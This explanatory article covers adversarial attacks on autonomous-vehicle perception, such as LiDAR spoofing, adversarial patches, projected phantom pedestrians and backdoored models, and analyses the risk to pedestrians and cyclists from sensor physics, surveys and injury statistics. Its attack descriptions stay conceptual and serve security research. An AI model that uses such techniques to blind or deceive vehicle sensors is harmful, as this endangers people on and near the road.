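# Attacks on autonomous vehicles that endanger pedestrians and cyclists

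## How an automated car senses and reacts to people

An automated car uses software to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. The software relies on data from sensors on the vehicle, mostly cameras, laser scanners and radar. Engineers call the chain of programs between the sensors and the brakes the driving stack. An attack on automated driving is a deliberate attempt to make some part of that stack err. People with no vehicle body around them, mainly pedestrians and cyclists, have the least protection when it does. Traffic engineers call them vulnerable road users.

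Pedestrians and cyclists now meet driverless cars on ordinary city streets. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the robotaxi company Waymo was operating in 14 cities at the start of September 2026. Two weeks later, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026) added Las Vegas to that count and reported that Waymo was still waiting for a permit in London. On 27 October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) described a further expansion in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, where Waymo's cars already run with nobody in the driver's seat.

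### One pedestrian, stage by stage

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb onto a crosswalk 40 metres ahead of an automated car doing 50 km/h. In most such cars, the software that detects and responds to her is made up of separate programs, each of which does one job and passes a fixed type of message to the next. Companies publish little about their driving software, so the details below come largely from Autoware, which is open-source and publicly documented.

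The camera records a flat image that shows shape and colour in detail but doesn't directly measure distance. A neural network, a program that has learned from labelled examples, turns the image into a list of boxes. Each box has a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score, according to *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026). Cameras are cheap but work badly in poor light.

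LiDAR sends out pulses of infrared laser light and times their echoes. Light takes about 270 billionths of a second to travel 40 metres and back. The sensor uses that delay and the direction of the beam to compute a point in three-dimensional space, and many thousands of these points make up a point cloud. The method works in the dark, but heavy rain, fog and snow weaken it, and the points become sparser with distance. A person returns far fewer points than a car.

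Radar does the same job with radio waves. An automotive radar typically sends a signal of steadily changing frequency and mixes the echo with the outgoing signal. The difference between the two gives an object's distance and its speed towards or away from the sensor. Darkness and bad weather hardly affect radar, but its resolution is much lower than that of a camera or a LiDAR, so it is worse at separating neighbouring objects or the parts of one object.

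Manufacturers combine these sensors differently. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars for Waymo's current system, and eight to eleven outside cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla's. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, adds thermal cameras. These counts are indicative and vary by model and market. The differences matter because an attack on LiDAR doesn't apply to a Tesla, and an attack on Waymo's cameras leaves its LiDAR and radar unaffected.

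In a car with several sensors, software must work out which camera box, group of laser points and radar echo belong to the same person, a process called sensor fusion. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the software matches their results. For instance, it may project the LiDAR box into the camera image and pair it with a camera box if the two overlap enough. In early fusion, the software combines raw or nearly raw data before any detector has run. Gupta and Passerone point out that a disturbance in one sensor's data can then spread into the combined data before any independent check, whereas late fusion keeps separate results that software can compare. Khan and colleagues note that late fusion is still vulnerable to an attacker who deceives the sensors independently of one another.

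In every frame (one image, or one sweep of the laser), the detector gives each person it detects a position, orientation, shape and class, according to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*. The same page describes an optional second LiDAR detector, which covers a smaller area on a finer grid to better detect nearby pedestrians and cyclists. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists twelve classes, including "pedestrian" and "bicycle".

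The planning software receives more than the detector's list of objects. A separate program removes the ground from the point cloud and passes on the remaining points as obstacles, whatever they belong to. Another marks blind spots from which someone could step out. An experiment that shows only that an attack deletes the woman from the detector's list therefore doesn't establish whether the attack deletes her from everything the planner receives.

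**Tracking.** A camera image or laser sweep gives a pedestrian's position at one moment. The tracker links these positions into a track, gives it an identity number and estimates the pedestrian's velocity. When new detections arrive, it predicts each tracked object's current position, matches the detections to existing tracks, updates the tracks that match, drops stale ones and starts new ones. Autoware's tracker publishes its results ten times a second by default, so a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between results. If one detector misses the pedestrian, the tracker keeps the track for a while, which is one reason many detector errors never change how a car drives.

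**Prediction.** The next program uses her position, class and velocity, along with a map, to predict where she may go. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that such maps hold road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, and that an error in the map can spread to the predictions. The prediction rules can be simple, as in one described in *map based prediction*, the documentation for an older version of Autoware. If a person on a crosswalk is moving, the program adds one path, to the exit she is heading for. If she is standing still, it adds two, one to each side, because the data don't indicate which way she means to go.

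**Planning.** The planner uses the predicted paths, obstacle points, blind spots and traffic signals to compute what the car should do. In Autoware the result is a trajectory, which is a sequence of points that each have a position, a velocity and an acceleration. For the woman on the crosswalk, the velocity should fall to zero before the car reaches her path.

Context also matters most at this stage, and software is still weak at using it. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, compare two roads with similar free space ahead. One is a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane. The other runs past a school just after lessons have ended, with a school bus waiting on the left and parked cars on the right. On the second road, the legal maximum speed may be too fast even though no sensor has failed, because a child may come out between the parked cars.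 Ullrich and colleagues judge that human drivers are still better at weighing such clues.

**Control.** Finally, controllers turn the trajectory into movement. Autoware uses one controller for steering and another for speed and acceleration. It also runs checks alongside them, including automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it computes that a collision is imminent.

Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, which Khan and colleagues call a "critical trust assumption". As a result, a small error in a stage near the sensors can make the car move incorrectly.

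### Modular and end-to-end driving

Some developers replace the chain of modules with a single learned system, which turns sensor data into a driving plan or directly into steering and braking commands. This approach, called end-to-end driving, avoids losing information between modules and stops errors accumulating from one to the next. However, according to Ullrich and colleagues, engineers find it much harder to see why the car acted as it did, to test the parts and to give safety guarantees. Early versions also coped worse with conditions unlike their training data. For these reasons, modular stacks still dominate on the road. Some designs combine the two approaches by keeping recognisable stages but training them together, and Ullrich and colleagues name Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, as companies moving that way.

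Most research on attacks has focused on the modular design. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, but excluded end-to-end systems. It is hard to say how far findings about trackers and planners apply to a car that has no separate tracker or planner.

### How much road the car needs to stop

All these stages take time, and the car keeps moving meanwhile. Its stopping distance is

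d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay between the moment the woman comes into view and the moment the brakes bite, and a the deceleration. The product v·t is the distance the car covers before it slows at all, and v²/(2a) is the distance it covers while braking.

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels about 7 metres before braking and about 16 metres while braking, so it needs about 23 metres to stop. The woman is 40 metres away, which leaves 17 metres to spare, or about 1.2 seconds at that speed. Hiding her for a single frame uses up almost none of that time, but if an attack hides her from the whole stack for more than 1.2 seconds, the car can't stop in time by braking at that rate, even if every program works perfectly afterwards.

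Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a one-second delay in braking is harder to recover from on a faster road. Wet or icy surfaces reduce the car's deceleration and lengthen the braking distance further.

### The vocabulary of attacks

Most attacks that matter to people outside the car are removal or injection attacks, which Khan and colleagues call "hiding" and "appearing" attacks. A removal attack makes a real object disappear from the sensor data or from the list of detected objects. An injection attack makes the software register an object that is not there. Removal is the obvious danger to a pedestrian in the car's path, since the car may not brake. Injection tends to cause unnecessary braking, and the harm depends on who is nearby.

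Spoofing means feeding a sensor a signal that causes a false reading, such as light that a LiDAR registers as an echo of its own pulse. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that causes a vision model to make errors when the pattern is in view. An attacker optimises the pattern by repeated calculation against the model. The patch needs no electronics in the scene and may look like a sticker or graffiti. Both methods manipulate the input to the sensors, as do 41 of the 48 studies in Khan and colleagues' survey.

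An attacker plants a backdoor before the car is on the road, by tampering with the training data or the model. The finished model behaves normally until it receives a chosen input, called the trigger. Ordinary testing can miss the backdoor if no test includes the trigger.

Reports often leave unclear how much of the car an attack affected. If a patch makes a detector miss a person in a set of photographs, that is a component-level success, because one model failed on single frames. A system-level effect changes how the whole driving stack behaves, so that the car collides, swerves or stops. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction central to their survey and write, "Component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm."

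The later stages can filter out an error or make it worse. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who spoofs a LiDAR so that a ghost vehicle appears ahead. A ghost directly in front of the car would cause immediate hard braking, but existing spoofing methods have trouble producing one so close. A ghost further off that persists and moves is more feasible. The tracker gives it a velocity, the prediction program extends its path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes for a conflict that exists only in the forecast. An experiment on the detector alone would not reveal the difficulty of placing a ghost close to the car, or how the later stages turn a distant one into a reason to brake.

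The test setting matters for the same reason. Researchers may use recorded sensor data, a simulator, a test track or a public road. Khan and colleagues found that most studies use only recordings or simulators, and they accept cost, safety rules and access to equipment as legitimate reasons for this. The car in a recording cannot respond, so a recording can show that a detector missed someone but not that the car would have hit them.

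### What the attacker knows and can reach

Every attack study makes assumptions about the attacker, and its results are hard to interpret without them. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target model, including its structure and learned parameters, and can calculate exactly how a change in the input changes the output. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and either works from its inputs and outputs or develops the attack on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the target. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's structure but not its parameters.

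*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) is a typical case. It studies a fixed camouflage on an attacker's own vehicle, and assumes the attacker has full access to the victim car's perception model, or to a substitute for it, but knows nothing about the tracking, prediction or planning software. White-box results like this are good evidence that a weakness exists, but weaker evidence that a stranger could exploit it in a commercial car, whose model is secret and may change with the next software update.

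The surveys do not quite agree on how much attackers need to know. Khan and colleagues find that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar assume white-box knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also count black-box attacks on radar, where the attacker estimates the signal's properties by observing it. Keeping a system's design secret probably helps a manufacturer somewhat, but it helps least with cameras.

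Attackers differ in access as well as knowledge. Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical, remote and privileged access. For road users, the practical distinction is between attacks from the roadside and attacks from inside the car. A roadside attacker changes something in the car's surroundings, or sends light or radio signals at its sensors, without touching the vehicle. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed to attack cameras this way as low, LiDAR as medium and radar as medium to high. An inside attacker can alter stored data, software or the model itself, either by breaking into the car's systems or by having helped build them. Planting a backdoor usually takes inside access, or at least influence over the training data, though its trigger may be something anyone could put on the road.

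## Who is harmed: occupants, other drivers or people outside the car

Knowing what an attacker can reach isn't enough to determine who would be hurt, and the term "victim" can obscure the answer. In computer security, it normally means the system under attack, so a paper may call a car the victim even if the attack would kill a pedestrian and only break the car's headlight. Zhang and colleagues follow this convention in their survey of 121 papers, which defines an attack's "target" as "the victim vehicle".

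### Four roles

An attacker deceives a sensor, model or controller, called the attacked system. The falsified object is what that system gets wrong, such as a person it misses, a sign it misreads or an obstacle that doesn't exist. The victim is whoever is harmed, and need not own, ride in or even notice the attacked car.

| Case | Falsified object | Attacker | Likely victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car misses a pedestrian | The pedestrian | Usually someone else | The pedestrian |
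| Patterned clothing stops a car | A stop sign that isn't there | The pedestrians wearing it | Occupants, or road users behind |
| A car swerves from a phantom and hits a cyclist | An obstacle that isn't there | Someone at the roadside | The cyclist |

The attacked system in all three cases is the car's perception software. Nothing else stays fixed.

The attacker who hides a pedestrian from a car may be the pedestrian herself. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (Chi, Msahli and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies that hid people from thermal cameras, which some cars use to detect pedestrians at night. Both altered the heat pattern the camera recorded, and both needed the pedestrian to carry or wear something. Unless someone tricks her into it, she is the attacker, the disguised object and the likely victim. A stranger who wanted to hurt her would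 need a method that works without her cooperation.

Pedestrians, usually the potential victims, become the attackers when they wear patterned clothing designed to stop a car. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used a substitute vision model to train a pattern to register as a stop sign, then put it on simulated pedestrians beside the road. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs. Two standing still together also failed to stop it, although the pattern biased the detector towards stop signs. Two moving along with the car brought it to a full stop in up to half of the runs.

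When an attack makes the car stop, the stop itself injures nobody, though passengers lose time and may be jolted. The greater danger is to anyone following too closely, whether a cyclist or the driver of an ordinary car. The attackers also run some risk, since they are walking next to a car whose software they have just disrupted.

The deception in the last case doesn't involve the cyclist, and the car may have detected her correctly the whole time. The collision depends on the planner as well as the phantom, because she isn't hit if the car brakes in its own lane. An experiment that tests only the detector would show that the injection attack succeeded, but it wouldn't include the cyclist.

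### Whom the surveys put at risk

The surveys rarely record victims, and mainly for that reason they give less support than expected to the common assumption that vehicles are the usual victims.

Zhang and colleagues describe each error with six attributes, including how precise it is, how long it lasts and how close it is to the attacked car. None of the six records the class of the falsified object or who was hurt. Their main table has separate categories for misread signs, traffic lights and lane markings, but groups pedestrians and cyclists under "object" with cars, cones and everything else. Their appendix lists 13 physical outcomes, among them collision, hard braking, stalling and driving off the road. Only "blocking other vehicles" mentions another road user, and "collision" doesn't specify who or what else is involved. The tables therefore don't show how many of the 121 papers cover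 attacks that falsify pedestrians or cyclists.

The survey's own three experiments all caused errors about other vehicles. Zhang and colleagues ran them on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. In the first, they switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second, and the tracker dropped the car's original track. In the second, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and the combined detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In the third, they shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, and the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. In at least the second experiment, the other vehicle could have been a pedestrian instead.

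Chi and colleagues reviewed 51 physical attacks from 2020 to 2024 and sorted them by the task attacked. Their 11 task labels include vehicle detection but not pedestrian detection, and they name traffic-sign recognition as the most common target. Their text describes about 19 attacks on sign recognition and about ten on vehicle detection, compared with two that hide pedestrians from thermal cameras. Their trajectory-prediction label covers pedestrians in principle, but the attacks they describe under it falsify or use vehicles and signs.

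Khan and colleagues also refer to signs in their definitions, describing a hiding attack as an attempt to make a traffic sign disappear and an appearance attack as one that makes an object look like a specific sign. Yet only four of the studies in their table target traffic-sign recognition, and many more attack general object detection or LiDAR point clouds. The two surveys chose their papers differently, so the prominence of signs in each depends partly on which papers it included.

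Some attacks directly endanger people outside the car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Wang and colleagues in which a pattern on a pedestrian's clothes made the car speed up and hit stationary pedestrians. They criticise the simulation because the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car, which gave the camera an unrealistically good view of the pattern.

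Some attacks make a car detect a pedestrian who isn't there, which endangers people inside the car, behind it or beside it. Chi and colleagues report that Nassi and colleagues projected an image of a pedestrian in front of a Tesla Model X, and its driver-assistance system treated the image as real. For their own survey, Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that creates a phantom pedestrian by deceiving the camera and LiDAR together. These attacks need to be classified with more care, because a count of attacks involving "pedestrians" would group them with attacks that hide a real person on a crosswalk.

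Research on pedestrian and cyclist safety seldom considers attacks, just as research on attacks seldom records pedestrians. *A systematic review of safety-critical scenarios* (Deshmukh, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 47 dangerous situations between automated vehicles and vulnerable road users from 39 papers. Human behaviour accounted for 44.7% of them, and environmental and vehicle factors for 27.7% each. Most of the environmental cases involved a blocked view, such as a pedestrian behind the corner of a building. Only about three of the 47 concern possible deception. Two of these involve displayed images, and the other involves a vehicle that sends false information to another.

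Researchers most often falsify signs and vehicles, and by convention they call the attacked car the "victim". They mostly don't record who would be injured.

### Why the research centres on vehicles

Part of the answer lies in the models. A car-following controller, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, computes acceleration from three quantities:

acceleration = f(v, s, Δv)

where v is the car's own speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the difference between their speeds. There is no variable for a person stepping off the kerb. Whatever an attacker does to such a controller, the model can only produce a rear-end collision, needless braking or a disturbance in the traffic behind.

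This doesn't explain the studies of cameras and LiDAR, because perception researchers can find pedestrians in both full driving simulators and recorded datasets. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues collected 1,517 images from five simulated towns in CARLA, and chose scenes with pedestrians on the pavement. Khan and colleagues made their phantom by cutting images of pedestrians out of KITTI, a widely used collection of driving data.

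Researchers focus on stop signs partly because they are easier to study than people. A stop sign is flat, stationary and nearly identical from one street to the next, while a person bends, turns, walks and changes clothes. Researchers also have existing collections of stop sign photographs to train and test on. Zhang and colleagues add that researchers usually choose stop signs because the danger of missing one is intuitive, and that other signs get much less attention.

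When an attack makes a car miss a stop sign, who is harmed depends on who is crossing the junction. If the junction is empty, nobody is hurt. If a lorry is crossing, the car's occupants may be hurt, and if a child is crossing, the child is. Zhang and colleagues class the outcome of these attacks as "rule violation", which is accurate but doesn't identify who is harmed. Studies of stop signs are thus more relevant to pedestrian safety than their titles suggest, provided that researchers put a pedestrian at the junction and measure what happens.

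Motive is a weaker explanation. An attacker who wants money might stage a crash between two cars, as in one attack designed around insurance fraud. Chi and colleagues also note that attackers may get the car to collide with them. However, their general attacker model assumes only that the attacker wants to cause an accident without being noticed, and the victim could be anyone. An attacker who wanted to hurt a particular person would, if anything, have reason to choose someone on foot.

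Researchers cannot responsibly hide a living person from a moving car to see whether it brakes, which limits physical testing. Khan and colleagues found real-world tests of any kind in only 15 of their 48 studies. Deshmukh and colleagues describe real-life testing around pedestrians and cyclists as difficult and risky, partly because people behave unpredictably. Some researchers use a substitute for a person, such as a traffic cone. The danger explains the shortage of track tests with people, but not the shortage of simulations, which put nobody at risk.

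The way researchers score attacks probably matters at least as much. The standard measure is the attack success rate:

success rate = successful samples ÷ total samples × 100%

An attack that makes a detector miss 80 of 100 parked vans gets the same score as one that makes it miss 80 of 100 children. Chi and colleagues consider this measure insufficient for assessing physical consequences and call for risk assessments that include road safety. Most authors have little reason to identify who would be harmed as long as a paper can report a complete result without doing so.

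### Why the victim changes the harm

The pedestrian on the crosswalk shows how much depends on this. The car approaching her at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop, including its normal half-second delay. Put an obstacle exactly that far away, and let an attack delay the braking by a further Δt seconds. The car uses up an extra v·Δt metres at full speed, and that much less distance remains for braking. Its speed u when it reaches the obstacle is

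u = √(2·a·v·Δt)

With a = 6 m/s², v = 13.9 m/s and Δt = 0.5 s, the impact speed u is about 9.1 m/s, or 33 km/h. Impact speed grows with the square root of the delay, so the first fractions of a second add the most speed. A delay of a tenth of a second gives an impact at about 15 km/h, and a full second gives about 46 km/h. If the delay is longer than roughly 1.2 seconds, the car reaches the point of impact before it starts to brake.

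If the car hits a parked car of equal weight at 33 km/h and the two move off together, the occupants' speed changes by roughly 16 km/h, and belts, airbags and the crumpling front spread the force. If it hits a pedestrian, who weighs perhaps 75 kilograms to the car's 1,800, the car barely slows. The pedestrian's body goes from almost no speed to around 30 km/h with no structure around it, and she may then hit the windscreen and the road.

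Injury statistics are consistent with the physics. Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier studies in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* and estimated a 5% risk of death at 30 km/h, 10% at 37 km/h and 50% at 59 km/h. These estimates imply a risk of about 7% at 33 km/h and a little over 20% at 46 km/h, the impact speed after a one-second delay. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, estimated that the risk of severe injury is 10% at 26 km/h and 25% at 37 km/h, with much higher risks for older people.

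*Relationship between Speed and Risk of Fatal Injury* (Richards, 2010) estimates that a car driver has about a 3% risk of dying in a frontal crash that changes the car's speed by 48 km/h. The change in the example is a third of that, and the risk to a belted occupant would be far below 1%. Side impacts are much more dangerous because there is less structure between the occupant and the other vehicle. These estimates come from different countries and years and use different measures of speed, so the ratio between them is only approximate, but there is no doubt about which risk is higher.

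The risk to cyclists is harder to estimate because researchers have fewer crashes to work from. The resulting curves generally show somewhat lower risk than those for pedestrians at the same impact speed. Risk also depends on the cyclist's direction of travel. A car at 33 km/h that hits a cyclist from behind while she is riding at 18 km/h closes on her at only 15 km/h, but there is no such reduction if she is crossing the car's path. In either case the cyclist may go under the wheels after falling, a danger that a curve based on impact speed alone describes poorly.

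Pedestrians and cyclists already make up a substantial share of deaths in ordinary traffic, though attack studies seldom count them. The World Health Organization's *Global status report on road safety 2023* estimated 1.19 million road deaths in 2021, of which 23% were pedestrians, 6% were cyclists and about 30% were occupants of cars and other light four-wheeled vehicles. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted 40,901 road deaths in 2023, including 7,314 pedestrians (about 18%) and 1,166 cyclists (about 3%). Almost none of these deaths involved an automated car, and the shares reflect how much people walk and cycle as well as how dangerous it is.

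### Malicious cases outside research

No deliberate attack on a car's perception is publicly known to have caused a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US regulator between July 2021 and May 2024 but don't attribute any of them to an attacker.

People have deliberately interfered with robotaxis without using optimised patterns or lasers. In San Francisco in 2023, activists who wanted driverless cars to stop placed traffic cones on their bonnets, which immobilised the cars by triggering their built-in caution. Elsewhere, crowds have vandalised or burned robotaxis.

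Researchers have demonstrated attacks on commercial vehicle hardware as well as in simulation. Besides the projected pedestrian, Chi and colleagues describe attacks on the lane detection of a Tesla Model S, the camera of a Tesla Model 3 and the radar of a Lincoln MKZ. In each case, researchers controlled the test and were trying to expose a weakness. The results show that commercial hardware can be deceived under some conditions, but they give little indication of how often a criminal would succeed against a moving robotaxi with several kinds of sensor. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion.

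*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, a report from the University of California's Institute of Transportation Studies, scores eight categories of attack published from 2017 to 2023 by how likely someone is to use them in daily life, taking account of cost, stealth and ease of deployment. Printed images, flat patches and camouflage stickers score highest. Chi and colleagues used similar criteria but favoured optical methods that don't imitate LiDAR signals, because these are cheap, hard to notice and easy to switch on and off. Both rankings are informed guesses, since there are no incidents to check them against, and neither is based on what the attacks would do to a pedestrian.

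The lack of known cases is somewhat reassuring, but an investigator could miss an attack. Light aimed at a sensor leaves no mark on the road, and someone can peel off a sticker before the police arrive. The car's recordings might show that it failed to detect a pedestrian, but they would show the same after an ordinary software error.

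## What pedestrians and cyclists look like in sensor data

Detectors miss people even without an attack, partly because a person produces less data than a car. A pedestrian covers fewer pixels in a camera image, returns fewer LiDAR points and reflects a weaker radar echo.

### In a camera image

The height or width of an object in an image is roughly

s = f·L/D

where L is the object's real height or width, D its distance and f the camera's focal length in pixels. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, describe the cameras behind that collection of recorded drives. Their images are 1,600 pixels wide and most have a 70° field of view, which makes f about 1,140 pixels. With such a camera, a woman 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide is 49 pixels tall and 14 wide at 40 metres. The rear of a car at that distance is 43 pixels tall and 51 wide, so it covers about three times the area.

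A car also keeps its shape, whereas people bend, turn, carry things and disappear from the waist down behind parked cars. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. With the software set to discard detections with a confidence score below 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of the pedestrians on average. The miss rate was about 21 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, 12 points higher for a joint in the arm or shoulder, and 5 points higher for a point on the head. These effects overlap, since whatever hides a knee usually hides the ankle too.

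Posture made a smaller difference. The detectors missed people with straight legs close together, a typical stance for someone waiting at a kerb, about 7 points more often than people in mid-stride. They missed people seen from the side 3 points more often than people facing the camera and 6 points more often than people facing away. Someone crossing in front of a car usually appears from the side. The gaps remained when Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked only at people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size doesn't explain them.

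The choice of detector mattered more than any of these factors. At the same confidence threshold, Cascade R-CNN missed 6% of pedestrians and MGAN missed 42%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 increased the share of pedestrians missed by a small general-purpose detector from 20% to 62%. Raising the threshold to avoid braking for objects that aren't there therefore makes a detector miss more pedestrians.

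In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li and colleagues (2023) found that eight pedestrian detectors missed an average of 44% of children and 24% of adults. The two best detectors missed only 5% of adults but about 26% of children, so the relative gap was larger in the better models. Although the sample had only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, the difference was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Li and colleagues attribute it mainly to children's smaller size. The average miss rate was also higher at night than by day, rising from 17% to 33% for men and from 17% to 37% for women.

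Both studies excluded pedestrians who appeared small in the image, so their results show little about distant ones. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used only people more than 60 pixels tall, and Li and colleagues used only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. The woman at 40 metres is 49 pixels tall, too small for either study, though a camera with a longer lens or more pixels could make her large enough to include. Both studies also scored single photographs, so they don't show how often a tracker would have compensated for a missed detection.

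### Darkness and clothing on a test track

Track tests measure how the whole braking system performs. The American Automobile Association (AAA) drove four 2024 and 2025 models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that crossed their path. According to AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the cars avoided the dummy in 18 of 20 runs by day and 12 of 20 at night. In AAA's 2019 tests, cars avoided the dummy in none of 16 night runs. The improvement is large but varied by model. At night, the Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in every run and the Chevrolet Malibu in one of five.

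High-visibility clothing had inconsistent effects after dark. With it, the Malibu succeeded three times instead of once, but the Honda Accord, which had avoided the plainly dressed dummy twice, did not react in any of five runs. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a similar failure. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 never slowed for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, even with extra street lighting. A Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one trial, whatever the dummy wore. Reflective strips help human drivers because they can recognise a person from the way the strips move, but IIHS researchers think the moving strips probably confused the cars' sensors.

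The tests used driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, with only a few runs per condition, and the results may not apply to a robotaxi with LiDAR. But they show that ordinary safety clothing can make these systems fail in some production cars, even without an attacker.

### In a LiDAR point cloud

Suppose a LiDAR measures at steps of 0.2° horizontally and 0.4° vertically. At 40 metres, neighbouring points are then 14 centimetres apart sideways and 28 centimetres apart vertically. A body 0.5 by 1.7 metres gets about 3.6 × 6.1 ≈ 22 points, and a car's rear, 1.8 by 1.5 metres, about 12.9 × 5.4 ≈ 69. In general,

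N ≈ w·h / (α·β·D²)

where w and h are the object's width and height, and α and β the two angular steps in radians. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the points.

| Object | Distance | Width × height in the image (pixels) | LiDAR points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 0.5 × 1.7 m | 20 m | 29 × 97 | 87 |
| | 40 m | 14 × 49 | 22 |
| | 80 m | 7 × 24 | 5 |
| Child, 0.35 × 1.1 m | 20 m | 20 × 63 | 39 |
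| | 40 m | 10 × 31 | 10 |
| | 80 m | 5 × 16 | 2 |
| Rear of a car, 1.8 × 1.5 m | 20 m | 103 × 86 | 277 |
| | 40 m | 51 × 43 | 69 |
| | 80 m | 26 × 21 | 17 |

The table treats each object as a solid rectangle, so real counts are usually lower. Beams pass between a person's legs and through a car's rear window, and dark cloth reflects little light. Real sensors also space their beams unevenly. *MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared four roadside LiDARs and found that the key factor is how many beams fall within the object's height. The uneven spacing of the study's 80-beam sensor put about three times as many beams on a target as even spacing would have.

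Cui and colleagues found that bicycles and e-bikes returned sparser points than cars. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025), a dataset recorded at several junctions, reports that point counts for pedestrians and two-wheelers drop markedly at around 70 metres, while vehicles can still have up to 100 points each at 100 metres. Darkness made little difference to the counts in *MR-LiDAR*.

The number of points needed depends on the task. Cui and colleagues judged that they needed at least 40 points to reliably determine a target's extent, position and orientation. In the example above, the woman produces 40 points at about 30 metres and the car at about 53. Detectors can register people from far fewer points, but less precisely.

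At 50 km/h the car needs 23 metres to stop, and at that distance she returns about 66 points. At 70 km/h, with the same delay and braking, it needs about 41 metres, so it has to start reacting when she returns only about 20 points. Sparse data are therefore a bigger problem on faster roads.

### In a radar echo

People reflect much less radar energy than other road users, according to *Polarimetric Radar Cross-Sections of Pedestrians at Automotive Radar Frequencies* (Deep, Held and colleagues, 2019). The difference in detection range is smaller, because echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance. A person who reflected a hundredth as much energy as a car would return an equally strong echo at about a third of the car's distance.

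Movement partly makes up for the weak echo. An object that approaches the radar at speed v raises the frequency of the echo by

Δf = 2·v·f₀/c

where f₀ is the radar's frequency and c the speed of light. At 77 GHz, a torso approaching at 1.4 metres per second shifts the echo by about 720 Hz, and a foot swinging forward at 4 metres per second shifts it by about 2,050 Hz. The legs and arms speed up and slow down with every step, so a walking person produces a rhythmic spread of frequencies called a micro-Doppler signature. Deep and colleagues note that it differs from the signatures of bicycles and cars.

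A bicycle's signature comes from its wheels and the rider's legs. The top of a rolling wheel moves forward at twice the bicycle's speed, while the point touching the road is momentarily still, so at 18 km/h the wheels alone spread the echo over speeds from 0 to 36 km/h. The pedals and the rider's feet add a slower rhythm, which stops when the rider coasts.

These signatures are less useful when a pedestrian crosses straight ahead, because Doppler shift reflects only movement towards or away from the sensor, and she has almost none of her own. *Doppler-Resilient 802.11ad-Based Ultra-Short Range Automotive Joint Radar-Communications System* (2019) shows that a walking pedestrian's strongest echo comes from the torso. When she is directly in the car's path, her torso has nearly the same Doppler shift as a lamp post at the same spot. A person standing still is even harder to distinguish, and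 Deshmukh and colleagues include radar's weakness with stationary pedestrians among the dangerous situations they list.

Most car radars also don't output the full signature, according to *Motion Classification and Height Estimation of Pedestrians Using Sparse Radar Data* (2021), although the sparse list of targets they output retains traces of the limb movement. *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that a signature helps to classify an object but not to locate it.

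### Thermal and event cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, so it works in the dark. On a cold night, a pedestrian's face and hands stand out clearly, while a car that has been parked for hours almost blends into the street. The contrast shrinks on a hot day, when the road may be as warm as skin. A thick coat also reduces contrast because it hides much of the body's heat. Thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels than ordinary ones, so a distant person covers fewer pixels in the image.

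Each pixel in an event camera produces a signal, called an event, only when brightness changes, and does so within a tiny fraction of a second. Swinging legs produce a burst of events, but a person standing still in front of a stationary car produces almost none. Once the car moves, every edge in the scene generates events, and the software has to separate the pedestrian from the background. The main public benchmarks, Waymo's and nuScenes, don't include event cameras, so there is much less evidence on how well they detect people.

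### Cyclists as a class of their own

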